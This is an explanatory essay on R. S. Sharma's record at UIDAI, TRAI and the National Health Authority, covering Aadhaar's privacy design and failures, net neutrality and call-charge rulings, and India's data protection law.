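# R. S. Sharma on AI governance and India's digital public infrastructure

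## Who is R. S. Sharma, and what did he help to build?

Ram Sewak Sharma is a retired Indian civil servant who led the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), then the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), and then the National Health Authority. UIDAI issues Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number linked to a resident's fingerprints, iris scans and basic personal details. About 1.3 billion people hold one. Sharma has defended Aadhaar against privacy critics, argued that telecom companies should be neutral towards the data they carry, and promoted open public platforms as an alternative to private ones.

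His record bears on AI governance because India now offers such platforms as a model. Prime Minister Narendra Modi did so at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where he said that India had built digital public infrastructure for over 1.4 billion people at very low cost. Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma (2025), in *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure*, open with that speech and name the convergence of AI with these systems as something governments must increasingly deal with. (The Sharma among the editors is the analyst Pranjal Sharma.)

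### Career

Sharma took a master's degree in mathematics at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur and in 1978 joined the Indian Administrative Service, the corps of senior officials that staffs the central and state governments. He started programming on the job. *R S Sharma, the bureaucrat who codes* (Mishra, 2017) reports that in 1986 he wrote an application in dBase, an early database language, to record stolen firearms in Begusarai, a high-crime district of Bihar. When a gun turned up, the program searched thousands of old records for a match. In 2000 he went to the University of California for a second master's, in computer science. IIT Kanpur's *Short CV of Dr. RS Sharma* also lists a PhD from IIT Delhi.

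IIT Kanpur's alumni profile, *Mr. Ram Sewak Sharma*, has the fullest list of his later posts. He took over at TRAI on 10 August 2015, according to its *Information note to the Press* (2015).

| Period | Post | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | Director General and Mission Director, UIDAI | Design and rollout of Aadhaar |
| 2013–2014 | Chief Secretary, Jharkhand | Head of the state's administration |
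| 2014–2015 | Secretary, Department of Electronics and Information Technology | Digital documents, signatures and identity checks |
| August 2015–September 2020 | Chairman, TRAI | Telecom and broadcasting regulation |
| February 2021–January 2023 | Chief executive, National Health Authority | Public health insurance and digital health records |
| September–December 2024 | Non-executive chairperson, Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC) | Government-backed network linking separate shopping apps |

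During the pandemic he also led the development of CoWIN, the platform that registered and recorded COVID-19 vaccinations. He stepped down as ONDC chair after about three months, reportedly for personal reasons, and stayed on its advisory council, according to Inc42's *R S Sharma Steps Down As Non-Executive Chairperson Of ONDC*. He is a visiting professor at IIT Kanpur.

IIT Kanpur's alumni profile of Sharma is more reliable for dates than for how much credit he deserves. At UIDAI, he was the senior official in charge and worked with its first chairman, the software entrepreneur Nandan Nilekani. The profile also credits him with a significant contribution to the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment system. His share in UPI is much harder to establish, because the system went live in 2016, after he had moved to TRAI, and another body runs it.

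### Digital public infrastructure and India Stack

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems for identity, payments or data exchange that use open standards and let public bodies and companies build services on them. The definition from India's G20 task force, which Srinivasan and colleagues reproduce, adds that these systems should have rules that promote inclusion and competition and respect human rights. A system can have the technical features without meeting these aims.

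India Stack is India's set of digital public infrastructure (DPI) systems, including Aadhaar, UPI, the document store DigiLocker and consent-based data sharing. *Data in India's Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI)* (Raghunath, 2026) traces the stack to software developers and entrepreneurs who volunteered through the group iSPIRT and pledged not to put private interests above the national one. Most of the technology predates the term DPI, which officials adopted at the G20 summit in New Delhi in 2023, ten years after Sharma left UIDAI.

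In *The UID pioneer thinks Aadhaar controversies miss the point* (Sharma, 2017), Sharma explains the purpose of Aadhaar with the story of a widow in Hamirpur who receives a state relief cheque for 25,000 rupees and cannot cash it. She has no bank account, and no identity document with which to open one. Eventually the village head gets her a card from the rural jobs scheme, and a bank accepts it. Sharma calls this a circular problem, because someone with two documents can easily get a third, but someone with none cannot get a first.

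With India Stack, the same woman could go to a bank's local agent, give her Aadhaar number and put a finger on a scanner. The bank sends both, encrypted, to UIDAI, which compares the print with the one it has on file for that number. This step, called authentication, checks only whether she is the number's holder. If the print matches and she agrees, UIDAI sends the bank a digitally signed copy of her basic details, and the bank opens and runs the account. She may offer a different identity document instead if she has one.

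The relief payment no longer needs a cheque. The state government sends an instruction with her Aadhaar number to the National Payments Corporation of India, a bank-owned company, which looks up the bank she has linked to that number and routes the money there. If her son in Delhi wants to send her money too, he uses UPI, which the same company operates. He enters her payment address and a PIN in an app, usually a private company's, and the money moves from his bank account to hers within seconds. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, UPI carried 70 percent of India's digital payment transactions in the financial year 2023–24.

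Suppose she then applies for a pension and has to prove her income. She uses DigiLocker, which the IT ministry runs, to fetch the certificate from the office that issued it and share it with the pension office. Staff there can check the digital signature instead of inspecting a photocopy. Her bank records go through a separate channel, where licensed intermediaries pass data between institutions with her consent.

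Srinivasan and colleagues compare the arrangement to a railway on which the state lays the track and public and private operators run the trains. The comparison describes the division of work fairly, but it leaves out how much the later steps can depend on the first. If the scanner fails to read a labourer's worn fingerprint and she has no other document, she is back where the widow started. Critics raised this problem early on, and Sharma replied that UIDAI had promised that service providers would have to make sure a technical fault excluded nobody. That duty falls on other agencies, and UIDAI cannot fulfil it for them through its software.

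### The net neutrality rule

Sharma had been at TRAI for four months when it asked the public whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for access to different websites. The dispute at the time was over Free Basics, Facebook's scheme for free access to a selection of sites, though TRAI avoided naming it in the rule that followed, as Albright Stonebridge Group's *India policy update* pointed out. That rule, TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016), took effect on 8 February 2016. It forbids operators from varying the price of data according to the content a customer uses, or from doing so indirectly through a side deal such as a refund. TRAI can order an operator in breach to withdraw the tariff and can fine it 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million rupees.

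The exceptions are narrow. Operators may cut prices for emergency services or in a grave public emergency. The rule does not cover closed networks that do not use the internet, unless someone uses them to evade it. Operators may also offer a limited amount of free data, as long as it gives access to the whole internet.

Operators had argued that free access to a few sites would bring poor people online, that these users would later pay for the rest, and that nobody had shown any harm. TRAI answered that people who could not afford data would still be unable to afford it after trying a few free sites, and that in a country where most people were still offline, operators would decide what newcomers knew of the internet. It also argued that an internet provider controls only one edge of a system that runs across many other networks, and that open protocols had let anyone offer a service without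 asking permission. TRAI said this openness would be lost if every network along the way charged by content.

TRAI then had to choose between a flat ban and judging each tariff on its merits, as the United States and the European Union did in different forms. Following the legal scholar Barbara van Schewick, it held that case-by-case review is expensive, leaves firms unsure what they may do, and favours those who can afford lawyers. So it chose the ban, as the Netherlands and Chile had. TRAI did not measure harm in India, but argued that once such pricing had spread, the damage might be impossible to quantify or undo. This is a respectable reason to act early, but some people who would have used the free sites got nothing instead, and TRAI did not measure that loss either.

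Sharma's view was close to the regulator's. In *Telcos are just data wheelers*, an interview with Dixit and Puliyenthuruthel, he said that telecom operators should be neutral toward whatever flows through their networks. In the electricity industry, "wheeling" means carrying someone else's power over one's own lines.

### The charge for connecting calls

When a customer of one mobile network calls a customer of another, the caller's operator pays the receiving operator a termination charge. Before Sharma arrived, TRAI had already lowered it from 30 paise a minute in 2003 (100 paise make a rupee) to 20 in 2009 and 14 in early 2015. *The Telecommunication Interconnection Usage Charges (Thirteenth Amendment) Regulations, 2017*, which TRAI issued in September 2017, cut the charge to 6 paise from 1 October and to zero from January 2020.

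The figure of 6 paise depends on what one counts as the cost of receiving a call. Some operators wanted a share of everything they spend, including past investment. TRAI counted only avoidable cost:

charge per minute = (yearly cost of all services − yearly cost of all services except receiving rivals' calls) ÷ minutes of rivals' calls received

A hypothetical operator that would save 6 billion rupees a year by refusing 100 billion minutes of such calls has an avoidable cost of 6 paise a minute. The calculation excludes head offices and spectrum because the operator would pay for them anyway. According to TRAI, most European regulators used the same method, and several of the Indian operators now opposing it had favoured its general approach in 2008–09.

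The cut clearly favoured Reliance Jio, which had entered the market in September 2016 with free voice calls. Jio's customers made many more calls to other networks than they received, so it was a net payer of the charge, while Bharti Airtel and other established operators were net earners, according to BloombergQuint's *Reliance Jio Prevails Over Airtel As TRAI Cuts Call Connect Charges*. In *For whom a lower MTC?*, Sharma's predecessor at TRAI, Khullar (2017), cited a reported gain to Jio of 50 billion rupees and an equal loss to the others. Airtel complained, in a statement carried by The Hindu, of a "completely non-transparent" calculation that benefited a single operator. According to Indian Infrastructure's *A Sharp Cut* (2017), a low charge helps new entrants in general, but only one stood to gain at that moment. About seventeen months after the cut, The Caravan (2019) published Daniel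 Block's investigation into how government decisions were helping Jio "monopolise the telecom sector".

Deccan Chronicle's *No question of any advantage from IUC cut* reported that Jio denied gaining anything, saying it had already passed the benefit on to customers, and that Sharma defended the costing as objective and scientific. He argued that modern networks carry voice as data, at a fraction of a paisa a minute. He said in BloombergQuint's *Why India’s Telecom Regulator Wants To Phase Out Call Connect Charges* that one megabyte holds about four minutes of good-quality speech. TRAI held that the established operators had helped to cause the lopsided traffic by charging more for calls to rival networks than for calls within their own, and that the gap was larger than the termination charge could explain.

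The complaint about secrecy is the weakest part of the case against Sharma. TRAI consulted for a year, published the comments it received, held a workshop at which operators questioned each other's cost data, and annexed its own calculation to the regulation. The zero charge is harder to defend, because it rested on a forecast that most calls would travel over the new networks within about two years. By Sharma's own estimate, only 15 or 16 percent of the country's network had converted when he made the cut. In December 2019 TRAI postponed the zero charge until January 2021 (Firstpost, 2019). TRAI also cited a fall in the average price of a call minute, from 50 paise in early 2015 to 31 in early 2017, as a sign that lower charges benefit consumers. Jio's free calls, which began in September 2016, probably account for part of that fall.

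The cut helped Jio, but nothing here shows that this was its purpose. Sharma has always rejected the accusation. As he left office, he told The Hindu that some decisions might have hurt some stakeholders "very badly" but that TRAI had tried to stay unbiased.

Sharma has changed his view of the telecom market. In an interview with Singh (2017), *Drop in revenue is a temporary phase*, he disputed that telecom was becoming an oligopoly. In ThePrint's *Does PM-WANI need a reset?* (2026), he calls Airtel and Jio "effectively a duopoly" that will keep raising prices. He proposes to counter them with PM-WANI, the public Wi-Fi scheme he helped design at TRAI, in which small shops sell internet access in cheap portions and users who have signed in once can connect anywhere. He says the scheme applied the concepts of digital public infrastructure. It has produced about 410,000 hotspots, against a target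 of 10 million for 2022. Digital policy expert Prasanto K. Roy blames the price shopkeepers had to pay for bandwidth. Mobile data has also become so cheap, at under 8 rupees a gigabyte, that few people look for a hotspot.

### Sources for his views

TRAI's regulations and recommendations are the best evidence of what the regulator decided and why, but they are the work of an institution. Its secretary, S. K. Gupta, signed the 2017 regulation on call charges. Sharma was responsible for such documents as chairman, but one can attribute an argument in them to him personally only where he also made it in his own name. TRAI's statements since September 2020 are not his, and in April 2026 it opened a consultation that questions the Wi-Fi model he helped to design.

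His book *The Making of Aadhaar* (2020) is a first-hand account by the official who ran the project. It is valuable on what the designers intended and which options they rejected, but much less so on whether Aadhaar worked, because he is judging his own performance. His newspaper columns, which Rupa Publications' author page, *Ram Sewak Sharma*, describes as frequent, are the best guide to his considered opinion at the time he wrote them. In interviews he answers critics directly, but editors cut what he says; Governance Now, which published the widow's story, warns that its transcript is not verbatim. In all of these sources, a figure he quotes in Aadhaar's favour is evidence that he believed it, but a second source is needed to treat it as a finding. His remarks about identity numbers or phone tariffs are not statements about AI, even if the same reasoning might apply.

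## Does Aadhaar protect privacy by design, as Sharma argues?

Sharma's claim that Aadhaar protects privacy by design is well supported for UIDAI's own database, but much less so for the many other databases that contain Aadhaar numbers. The difference comes from what data UIDAI collects and returns, and what others record.

### Enrolment and authentication

To enrol, a resident gives her name, age, gender and address to an enrolment agency, which photographs her and scans her fingerprints and irises. The agency sends all of this to UIDAI's central database. According to a diagram by India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), UIDAI then compares her details and biometrics with those already on the register to find duplicates, checks the quality of the data, and either assigns her a number or sends a rejection letter.

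The biometric search is the hard part, because UIDAI has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If software wrongly matched two strangers only once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer to a register of a billion people would still produce one false match on average. Sharma told Governance Now that fingerprints are only about 95 percent accurate at establishing that a person is unique, which is why UIDAI added iris scans. Usha Ramanathan, in *The future of technology*, quotes a 2016 blog post in which Sharma compared the project to a moon shot and admitted that UIDAI had started with no data to show that biometrics would be accurate enough.

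Passing the check shows only that a person has no number yet, not that the name is real. In 2015, someone obtained a valid number in the name of the Hindu god Hanuman, according to the news site The Quint.

Authentication is a much easier comparison, because the person says who she is and UIDAI checks a single record.

| Step | What UIDAI receives | What it sends back | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
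| Enrolment | Four personal details, photograph, fingerprints, iris scans | A number or a rejection letter | The whole record |
| Authentication | Aadhaar number, plus a fingerprint, iris scan, face image or one-time password (OTP) from the holder's phone | Yes or no | A log entry that omits the purpose |
| Electronic identity check (e-KYC) | The same, with the holder's consent | A signed copy of her basic details | A log entry that omits the purpose |

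### Sharma's defence of the design

In 2017 The Hindu published Sharma's defence of Aadhaar alongside a critic's view. He based his case on "privacy by design", the principle that engineers should build privacy into a system from the start. UIDAI therefore collected as little data as it could. In the Governance Now interview, he recalled "a strong suggestion" to record place of birth, which UIDAI rejected. UIDAI also made the number random, so nobody can work out a holder's home district or a relative's number from it, as one could with a postcode or a vehicle registration.

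Sharma argued that UIDAI does not know enough to carry out surveillance. It permits no downloads or searches of its data, and its log does not record whether someone authenticated to collect grain or to buy a SIM card. The details of each transaction stay with the shop, bank or ministry. The holder has to present a finger to authenticate, and can lock her number against any use. At a later book launch, Founding Fuel reported, he described the separation of records as a "one way linkage", in which the bank knows a customer's Aadhaar number but Aadhaar has no record of her bank account.

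These protections are real. A UIDAI employee could not look up someone's bank balance or medical history in the central database. But Sharma overstates two points. He wrote in The Hindu that UIDAI answers an authentication request only with yes or no, but e-KYC, which he praised in the same article, shares personal details. His "minimal" list of four facts also omits fingerprints and iris scans, which are the most sensitive data UIDAI has because nobody can replace them after a leak.

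### One number in many databases

The critic beside him, from the research group the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), called Aadhaar mass surveillance technology. He argued that one should judge a technology by what someone could do with it tomorrow, since the good intentions of its founders will not bind their successors. He wanted three changes:

- **Smart cards with a PIN in place of biometrics.** A person has to cooperate to use a PIN, whereas a fingerprint can identify someone who is unconscious or unwilling. UIDAI could then destroy its biometric database.
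- **No central log of authentications.** The regulations of 2016 told UIDAI to keep the log for five years. The critic thought that time stamps and device identifiers would easily give away the purpose that the log omits.
- **No Aadhaar numbers in other databases.** Where an organisation must verify identity, UIDAI should give it a token instead.

The last of these is the most damaging to Sharma's case. A hospital might keep a list of Aadhaar numbers and diagnoses, while a rural jobs scheme keeps a list of Aadhaar numbers, names and bank accounts. Anyone who obtains both lists can match the rows and learn which named worker has which disease. UIDAI plays no part in this and would not know it had happened. The randomness of the numbers does not prevent it, because matching only requires both lists to use the same number for each person.

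With tokens, UIDAI would give the hospital one code for the worker and the jobs scheme a different one. The two lists would no longer share an identifier, and only UIDAI could tell that the codes belong to the same person. The critic accepted that police could still combine records with proper authorisation.

In 2018 UIDAI adopted part of this idea. It introduced a virtual ID, a temporary 16-digit number that a holder can generate, give out in place of her Aadhaar number and later replace. It also began to issue tokens that differ between organisations. These measures help with new records, but not with the Aadhaar numbers that organisations had already stored, and a holder has to know that the virtual ID exists to use it.

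The Quint's *“I Have Not Lost” & 9 Aadhaar Claims that RS Sharma Should Explain* describes "resident data hubs" that state governments built from UIDAI's data while Sharma ran the agency. Andhra Pradesh used such data to build search systems that could bring up a person's medical details, family and property. Sharma said that keeping records separate would prevent this kind of profiling.

### The 2018 challenge

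Sharma had long maintained that the number itself was harmless. In May 2017 CIS reported that government websites were publishing Aadhaar numbers together with people's financial details. It estimated that four websites alone had exposed about 130 million people, according to *The R.S. Sharma Fiasco Is Proof of Aadhaar's Inescapable Nature*, an article in The Wire by one of the researchers. Sharma replied with a blog post, *There has been no Aadhaar 'data leak'*, which Thejesh (2017) disputed in *Dear Mr R S Sharma*. He told Governance Now that Aadhaar "is not a private number", and that India's right-to-information law requires lists of welfare recipients to be public anyway. But villagers can spot a false claimant from a list of names, without anyone's Aadhaar or bank account number.

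On 28 July 2018 Sharma, by then chairman of TRAI, posted his own Aadhaar number on Twitter with a challenge, quoted by Firstpost: "Show me one concrete example where you can do any harm to me!" Within two days people had published his phone number, date of birth, postal address, tax number, voter ID and frequent flyer number, as well as family photographs from his WhatsApp profile. According to NDTV, he answered that there was "so far no success", since much of this was already public.

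On the same Saturday, Anivar Aravind, a Twitter user, paid Sharma one rupee through the payment app BHIM, using only his Aadhaar number. The app looked up the bank linked to the number through the National Payments Corporation of India, and Aravind learned from the response that Sharma banked with Bank of India. Sharma's "one way linkage" accurately described UIDAI, which did not know his bank. But the payments corporation did, and anyone with his Aadhaar number could learn it by sending him a rupee.

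On Sunday, UIDAI said that none of the information came from its database or servers and dismissed the posts as "cheap publicity", according to The Asian Age's *Dare goes wrong?*. Sircar's *One Rupee Battle* reports that Sharma denied on Monday night that the rupee had arrived. The Quint offers a likely explanation: BHIM did not show such payments to the recipient, who would see them only on a bank statement. By Tuesday, Sharma was calling the deposit an "interesting hack" in a column for The Indian Express. Scroll.in's *‘I’m not saying anyone should share their Aadhaar number publicly’* reports that he also said in the column that he was not suggesting others publish their Aadhaar numbers. The Aadhaar Act forbids publishing them, according to The Quint.

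In a second column on 9 August, Sharma (2018) went through the alleged harms one by one. More than 500 attempts to authenticate as him had failed because the one-time password (OTP) went to his phone. The odds support him, since 500 blind guesses at a six-digit code, which has a million possible values, have about a 0.05 percent chance of success. An impostor had talked Air India into revealing Sharma's frequent flyer number, but failed to book a first-class ticket to New York when the airline asked for stronger proof. Sharma blamed the airline for asking only basic questions before revealing the number. He concluded that Aadhaar was safe and told readers, "Do not be afraid to share your Aadhaar number, whenever and wherever needed."

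Both sides treated the week as a single test, although it was relevant to three separate claims. Sharma was right that nobody had broken into the central database, and The Wire, otherwise critical of him, agreed. But this did not prove that Aadhaar was secure. In January 2018, according to The Quint, a reporter for The Tribune had paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees for a login that displayed Aadhaar holders' names, addresses, phone numbers and photographs.

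The evidence from that week is mixed on whether an Aadhaar number helps people link records. People found Sharma's mobile number by searching the web, and his voter ID had no link to Aadhaar. The one-rupee payment is the clearest case in which the Aadhaar number alone revealed something new. The Wire argues more broadly that every service asks for Aadhaar, so it connects more records than a phone number or an email address does.

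Whether knowing someone's Aadhaar number can cause harm depends on what counts as harm. Sharma looked for stolen money or a breached database, and found neither. The Quint counted any unintended use of someone's data, which would include even a prank. Most people would want to prevent some things that fall between these definitions, such as a stranger opening online accounts with a mocked-up copy of their card, as some users did with a copy of Sharma's. A speaker in the Parliament of India (2018) warned that payments without consent could expose people to blackmail and money laundering.

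The dare could not have settled this anyway. A thief has no reason to announce himself on Twitter, and Sharma was an expert who knew to ignore unexpected one-time passwords. A case from 2017 is better evidence. UIDAI fined Airtel Payments Bank 25 million rupees and suspended its e-KYC licence after complaints that it had opened accounts without customers' informed consent. Their cooking-gas subsidies had gone into accounts they did not know they had, and none of this required a database breach.

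### The farm payments of 2020

In January 2020 someone registered Sharma for PM-KISAN, a central government scheme that pays small farmers 6,000 rupees a year. He had not applied, and he was ineligible because he paid income tax. He received three instalments of 2,000 rupees between March and August. He confirmed this to The Quint (*Ex-TRAI & UIDAI Chief RS Sharma Finds PM KISAN Cash in His Account*) and wrote to his bank to ask where the money had come from.

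There is little evidence that this was Aadhaar fraud, as some accounts call it. The money went into an account that Sharma's family used for its orchard, so no fraudster profited. That account dates from August 2019, a year after his tweet, so whoever registered him had a source other than the tweet. Sharma is on record as a farmer in Uttar Pradesh, and his explanation that the state government added him without checking his eligibility is plausible. His Aadhaar number, bank account and land record all matched, yet the system paid an ineligible person three times. Authentication confirms who someone is, so an agency that treats it as proof of entitlement will make this mistake. In other cases that The Quint investigated, swindlers used publicly available Aadhaar numbers with new bank accounts and collected the money themselves.

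### When the fingerprint fails

For poor households the more serious risk is that the system fails to recognise them. Sharma knew this by 2011, when he told the magazine Frontline, in an interview Ramanathan quotes, that hard labour roughens the fingers and that the resulting poor-quality prints "pose a challenge for later authentication". He said fingerprints were nevertheless the basic method. UIDAI's 2010 enrolment trial had avoided very remote areas where many people did work such as tea picking, so that worn fingers would not be over-represented. A trial published in 2012 found that authentication worked best for people aged 15 to 60. Ration shops and pension schemes still adopted fingerprints.

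Mudliar (2026), in *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency*, draws on a decade of fieldwork in rural India to describe how households collect grain from a ration shop. Every month, a member of the household brings the ration card. The dealer connects a handheld machine to the internet, enters the card number and selects the member's name, and the member puts a finger on the scanner. If the print matches, the dealer releases the grain. After three failed scans, the member may have to wait several hours, sometimes a day, to try again, or else use a one-time password (OTP). The OTP requires a working phone with the number registered with Aadhaar, and in some families the only handset is with the main earner, who is out at work. If neither method works, the household gets no grain.

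In guidance quoted by Ramanathan, UIDAI tells agencies that when a fingerprint fails, they should try other fingers, then the iris or an OTP, then another member of the family, and finally accept a card or a PIN. This makes agencies responsible for handling failures. Sharma relied on this division of duties at the book launch, where he argued that exclusion comes from the uses of Aadhaar and not from Aadhaar itself. He said that whether to make it mandatory "is a public policy question". This is a fair description of who is responsible, but UIDAI's designers had expected fingerprints to fail and still left the remedy to others.

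UIDAI's guidance says only that "a small percentage" of holders will be unable to use biometrics. An example with assumed figures, not measured ones, shows how much depends on that percentage:

households refused = households × share whose fingerprints fail × share of those who cannot use an OTP

If a shop serves 1,000 households, fingerprints fail for 5 percent of them in a month, and 40 percent of those cannot use an OTP, the shop refuses 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 20 households. With four people in each, 80 people go without their grain, while the shop can truthfully report a 98 percent success rate. The harm depends greatly on whether the same people are refused every month. If server faults cause the failures, up to 240 households might each miss one month in a year, whereas worn fingers would exclude the same 20 households every month.

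Success rates also don't measure the burden that authentication places on families. Many farming families in Mudliar's study send their children to the shop because children's fingerprints scan better. Official data she obtained for rural Rajasthan showed that children from households below the poverty line authenticated disproportionately often, and she concludes that they miss several days of school to do it. Khera (2019) argues in *Aadhaar* that exclusion from rations and pensions is routine, although officials describe it as rare or as a teething problem.

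### The Supreme Court and after

In September 2018, two months after Sharma's challenge, the Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar Act by four to one. The majority allowed the state to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax, but not for bank accounts or mobile phones. It also cut the period for which UIDAI may keep authentication logs from five years to six months, which partly met the CIS critic's request. The Court struck down private companies' use of the database, but, as Ramanathan points out, the government soon restored it by ordinance. In a 2021 reply to the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, the government confirmed that Parliament can make authentication mandatory for further purposes, and that the government can permit new uses "in the interest of State".

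The government widened access in January 2025 by letting selected private companies apply for it, according to Huynh (2025), in *Public Infrastructure and Private Surveillance in India's Aadhaar System*. HyperVerge, a company that offers Aadhaar-linked identity checks, has a privacy policy that allows it to train its facial recognition models on users' personal information. It leaves clients such as banks to obtain consent, and Huynh doubts that many customers know HyperVerge is involved. The digital identity expert Ritul Gaur told Huynh that the more immediate danger is people being shut out of services when face authentication fails because of cheap cameras, bad light or weak internet connections.

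Policy on requiring Aadhaar is inconsistent in late 2026. From 1 October the government required biometric authentication for subsidised cooking-gas refills. In *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, Burt (2026) sees this as the end of any real choice. Two weeks later the social justice ministry announced that people could receive scheme benefits without Aadhaar, according to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026). Then the minister for village government said that his schemes would rely on voter cards instead, because an agency could make anyone an Aadhaar card "within five minutes", according to IANS's *Rahul Gandhi, Rajiv Ranjan Singh engage in war of words* (2026). The duplicate check does not address his complaint about who can get a card, since it tests only whether the applicant already has a number.

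To address the problem of worn fingerprints, UIDAI has announced face authentication for ration shops, which states can add to their own systems, according to Patrika's *चेहरा दिखाइए, पहचान कराइए* (2026). This may well help labourers, but it creates a new problem for blind people, many of whom cannot complete the scan without help. Mohanty (2026) reports in *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication* that on 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court threatened the government and UIDAI with contempt proceedings unless they set a fixed timeline for an accessible version. The Court said that people who cannot authenticate independently are effectively excluded from rations, pensions and banking. Sharma's distinction between Aadhaar and its uses is of little help here, because the obstacle is in the authentication step itself, which is UIDAI's responsibility.

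## Who should own and control personal data?

On 16 July 2018, TRAI recommended that people should own the data companies hold about them. In 2023, Parliament passed a law that gives people rights over their data but does not make them its owners. Sharma has since gone further than TRAI and argued that patients should be able to sell their medical records. India's experience with health records suggests that owning data is of little use to people unless whoever holds it has a duty to hand it over.

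### TRAI's recommendations

In *Privacy, Security and Ownership of the Data in the Telecom Sector* (2018), the regulator TRAI distinguished ownership, a property right, from control, the power to make decisions about data. It concluded that users own their personal data and that the companies holding it are "mere custodians".

TRAI's reasoning was more cautious than the word "owns" suggests. Some respondents had warned that data is unlike other property because anyone can copy it endlessly, and TRAI agreed that privacy is not solely a property right. It also thought it illogical to let people transfer all rights over their data, since they could then lose access to it, which makes this kind of ownership close to a set of permanent rights.

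Companies would have to ask for consent separately for each purpose, in a short notice in the user's language and without pre-ticked boxes. Users could later withdraw their consent. TRAI also wanted to forbid companies to collect more data than a service needs. It gave the example of torch apps, which asked for access to the camera, microphone and contact list, although turning on a phone's flash requires only a connection between the battery and the light. TRAI wanted to hold companies responsible for unintended harm even when the user had consented.

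Users could take their data to another provider (portability) and have the old one delete it, unless another law required the company to keep it. They could also remove pre-installed apps that the phone can work without. Companies could not use metadata, such as the time of a call or a device's internet address, to identify individuals. TRAI pointed out that an internet address may reveal nothing by itself but can identify a person when combined with subscriber records.

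TRAI proposed moving data between companies through intermediaries modelled on "account aggregators", which India's central bank had authorised in 2016 for bank records. A telecom version might let someone with no credit history show a lender years of paid phone bills. An intermediary that lets a person grant, review and withdraw permission to share data is now called a consent manager.

### Telecom rules for phones and browsers

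TRAI also recommended that the licence conditions protecting telecom customers' privacy should apply to devices, operating systems, browsers and apps until India had a general data protection law. It compared networks to pipes and devices to faucets, because a user's data must pass through both. Phones and their software now record the calls, locations and browsing that only operators used to see, and no licence covers the companies that make them.

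Nine months earlier, in *Privacy, Security and Ownership of Data in the Telecom Sector*, Matthan, Venkataraman and Patri (2017) had told TRAI that it was exceeding its remit. They argued that it could set standards for telecom and internet providers, but many of its questions belonged to the IT ministry. TRAI replied that it had a mandate to protect telecom users and was leaving the wider issues to a committee under the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna, which was already drafting a law.

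This reply is only partly convincing. It explains why phones matter to telecom customers, but not why a telecom regulator should set the rules for phones. TRAI also said it had considered only operators, devices and users, but then made recommendations for "all the entities in the digital ecosystem". In TRAI's defence, the government was free to ignore these recommendations.

Matthan and colleagues also doubted that consent was sufficient protection, because people tire of consent requests and companies use the agreements to limit their own liability. They proposed that companies should be liable for violating people's data rights even when users had agreed to the terms, and that independent auditors should detect harms that individuals could not see. TRAI agreed that consent does not excuse harm, but it still held that individuals are the best judges of how sensitive their information is.

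Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected to the licence conditions themselves. These conditions require operators to install monitoring equipment for security agencies and keep some user data in India, and they prohibit bulk encryption. TRAI could answer that it wanted to extend only the conditions that protect privacy, but the conditions it cited when it called the existing framework "fairly robust" included monitoring facilities and keeping data in India.

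The licences also limited encryption keys to 40 bits unless an operator obtained permission. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough for a computer to try them all. TRAI noted that UIDAI uses 256-bit keys for authentication data. It asked the telecom department to review the limit, but did not make the review a condition of extending the licences. Mozilla was right to see a danger here, although it also welcomed the proposals on consent, portability and pre-installed apps.

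### The DPDP Act

The Srikrishna committee reported eleven days after TRAI and rejected data ownership in favour of fiduciary duty, as The Wire's *Why the Srikrishna Committee Rejected Ownership of Data* explains. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in the interest of the person who depends on them. Several critics drew on TRAI's recommendation to complain that the committee had given citizens less than they were due.

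Health data shows why the committee's approach is easier to apply. A medical record describes the patient, but a doctor wrote it and the hospital may need it to defend itself in court. A genetic test also reveals something about the patient's siblings. To make such a record someone's property, the law would have to pick one owner, whereas it can impose duties on everyone who holds a copy.

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023, seven months after Sharma left the National Health Authority. The Act kept the idea of the fiduciary but dropped some of what TRAI had wanted.

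| Issue | TRAI, 2018 | DPDP Act, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | The user owns the data and companies are custodians | The person has rights and companies are "data fiduciaries" |
| Consent | Separate for each purpose, with a right to withdraw | Specific and given by a clear action, with a right to withdraw, but certain "legitimate uses" need none |
| Portability | A right, subject to other laws | No such right |
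| Deletion | A right, subject to other laws | A right, unless the purpose or another law requires the data |
| Government | The same framework as for companies, with no recommendation on exceptions | The central government can exempt its own agencies |
| Enforcement | A complaints mechanism, with no details | A Data Protection Board whose members the central government appoints |

The loss of portability matters most in practice. Earlier drafts included it, but the government dropped it in 2022. The Act lets a person ask a company for a summary of her data, which is much less useful than a file that another company's computers can read. It also provides for consent managers, which can pass on her permission, but she has no general right to make a company send her data to a competitor.

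TRAI had argued that the same rules should cover the government because it collects personal data too. It only repeated the Supreme Court's test for exceptions, that they must be necessary and proportionate. Under the Act, the central government can exempt agencies on grounds such as security and public order. State bodies can also use data they already hold to provide subsidies, benefits and licences without asking again. *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* (Chakravarty, 2026) criticises this power to process data without consent. The power affects poor households most, because they depend on such benefits and are least able to refuse.

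Members of India's Data Protection Board serve two-year terms that the government can renew, so a member who wants to stay has a reason not to rule against a ministry. Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, doubts that the Board will be independent. TRAI did not say who should run the complaints mechanism it proposed, so its proposal is no better on this point.

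The Board still has no members. The Act's rules, as published by the government in November 2025, created the Board at once, opened registration for consent managers after a year, and gave companies until May 2027 to meet most of their duties. The IT ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026. An official told Hindustan Times that the ministry had not finalised the appointments by 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Consent managers have to register with the Board, so nobody can approve them yet. Courts have meanwhile been sending litigants to the Board, according to Chaudhary's *India's Data Protection Board* (2026).

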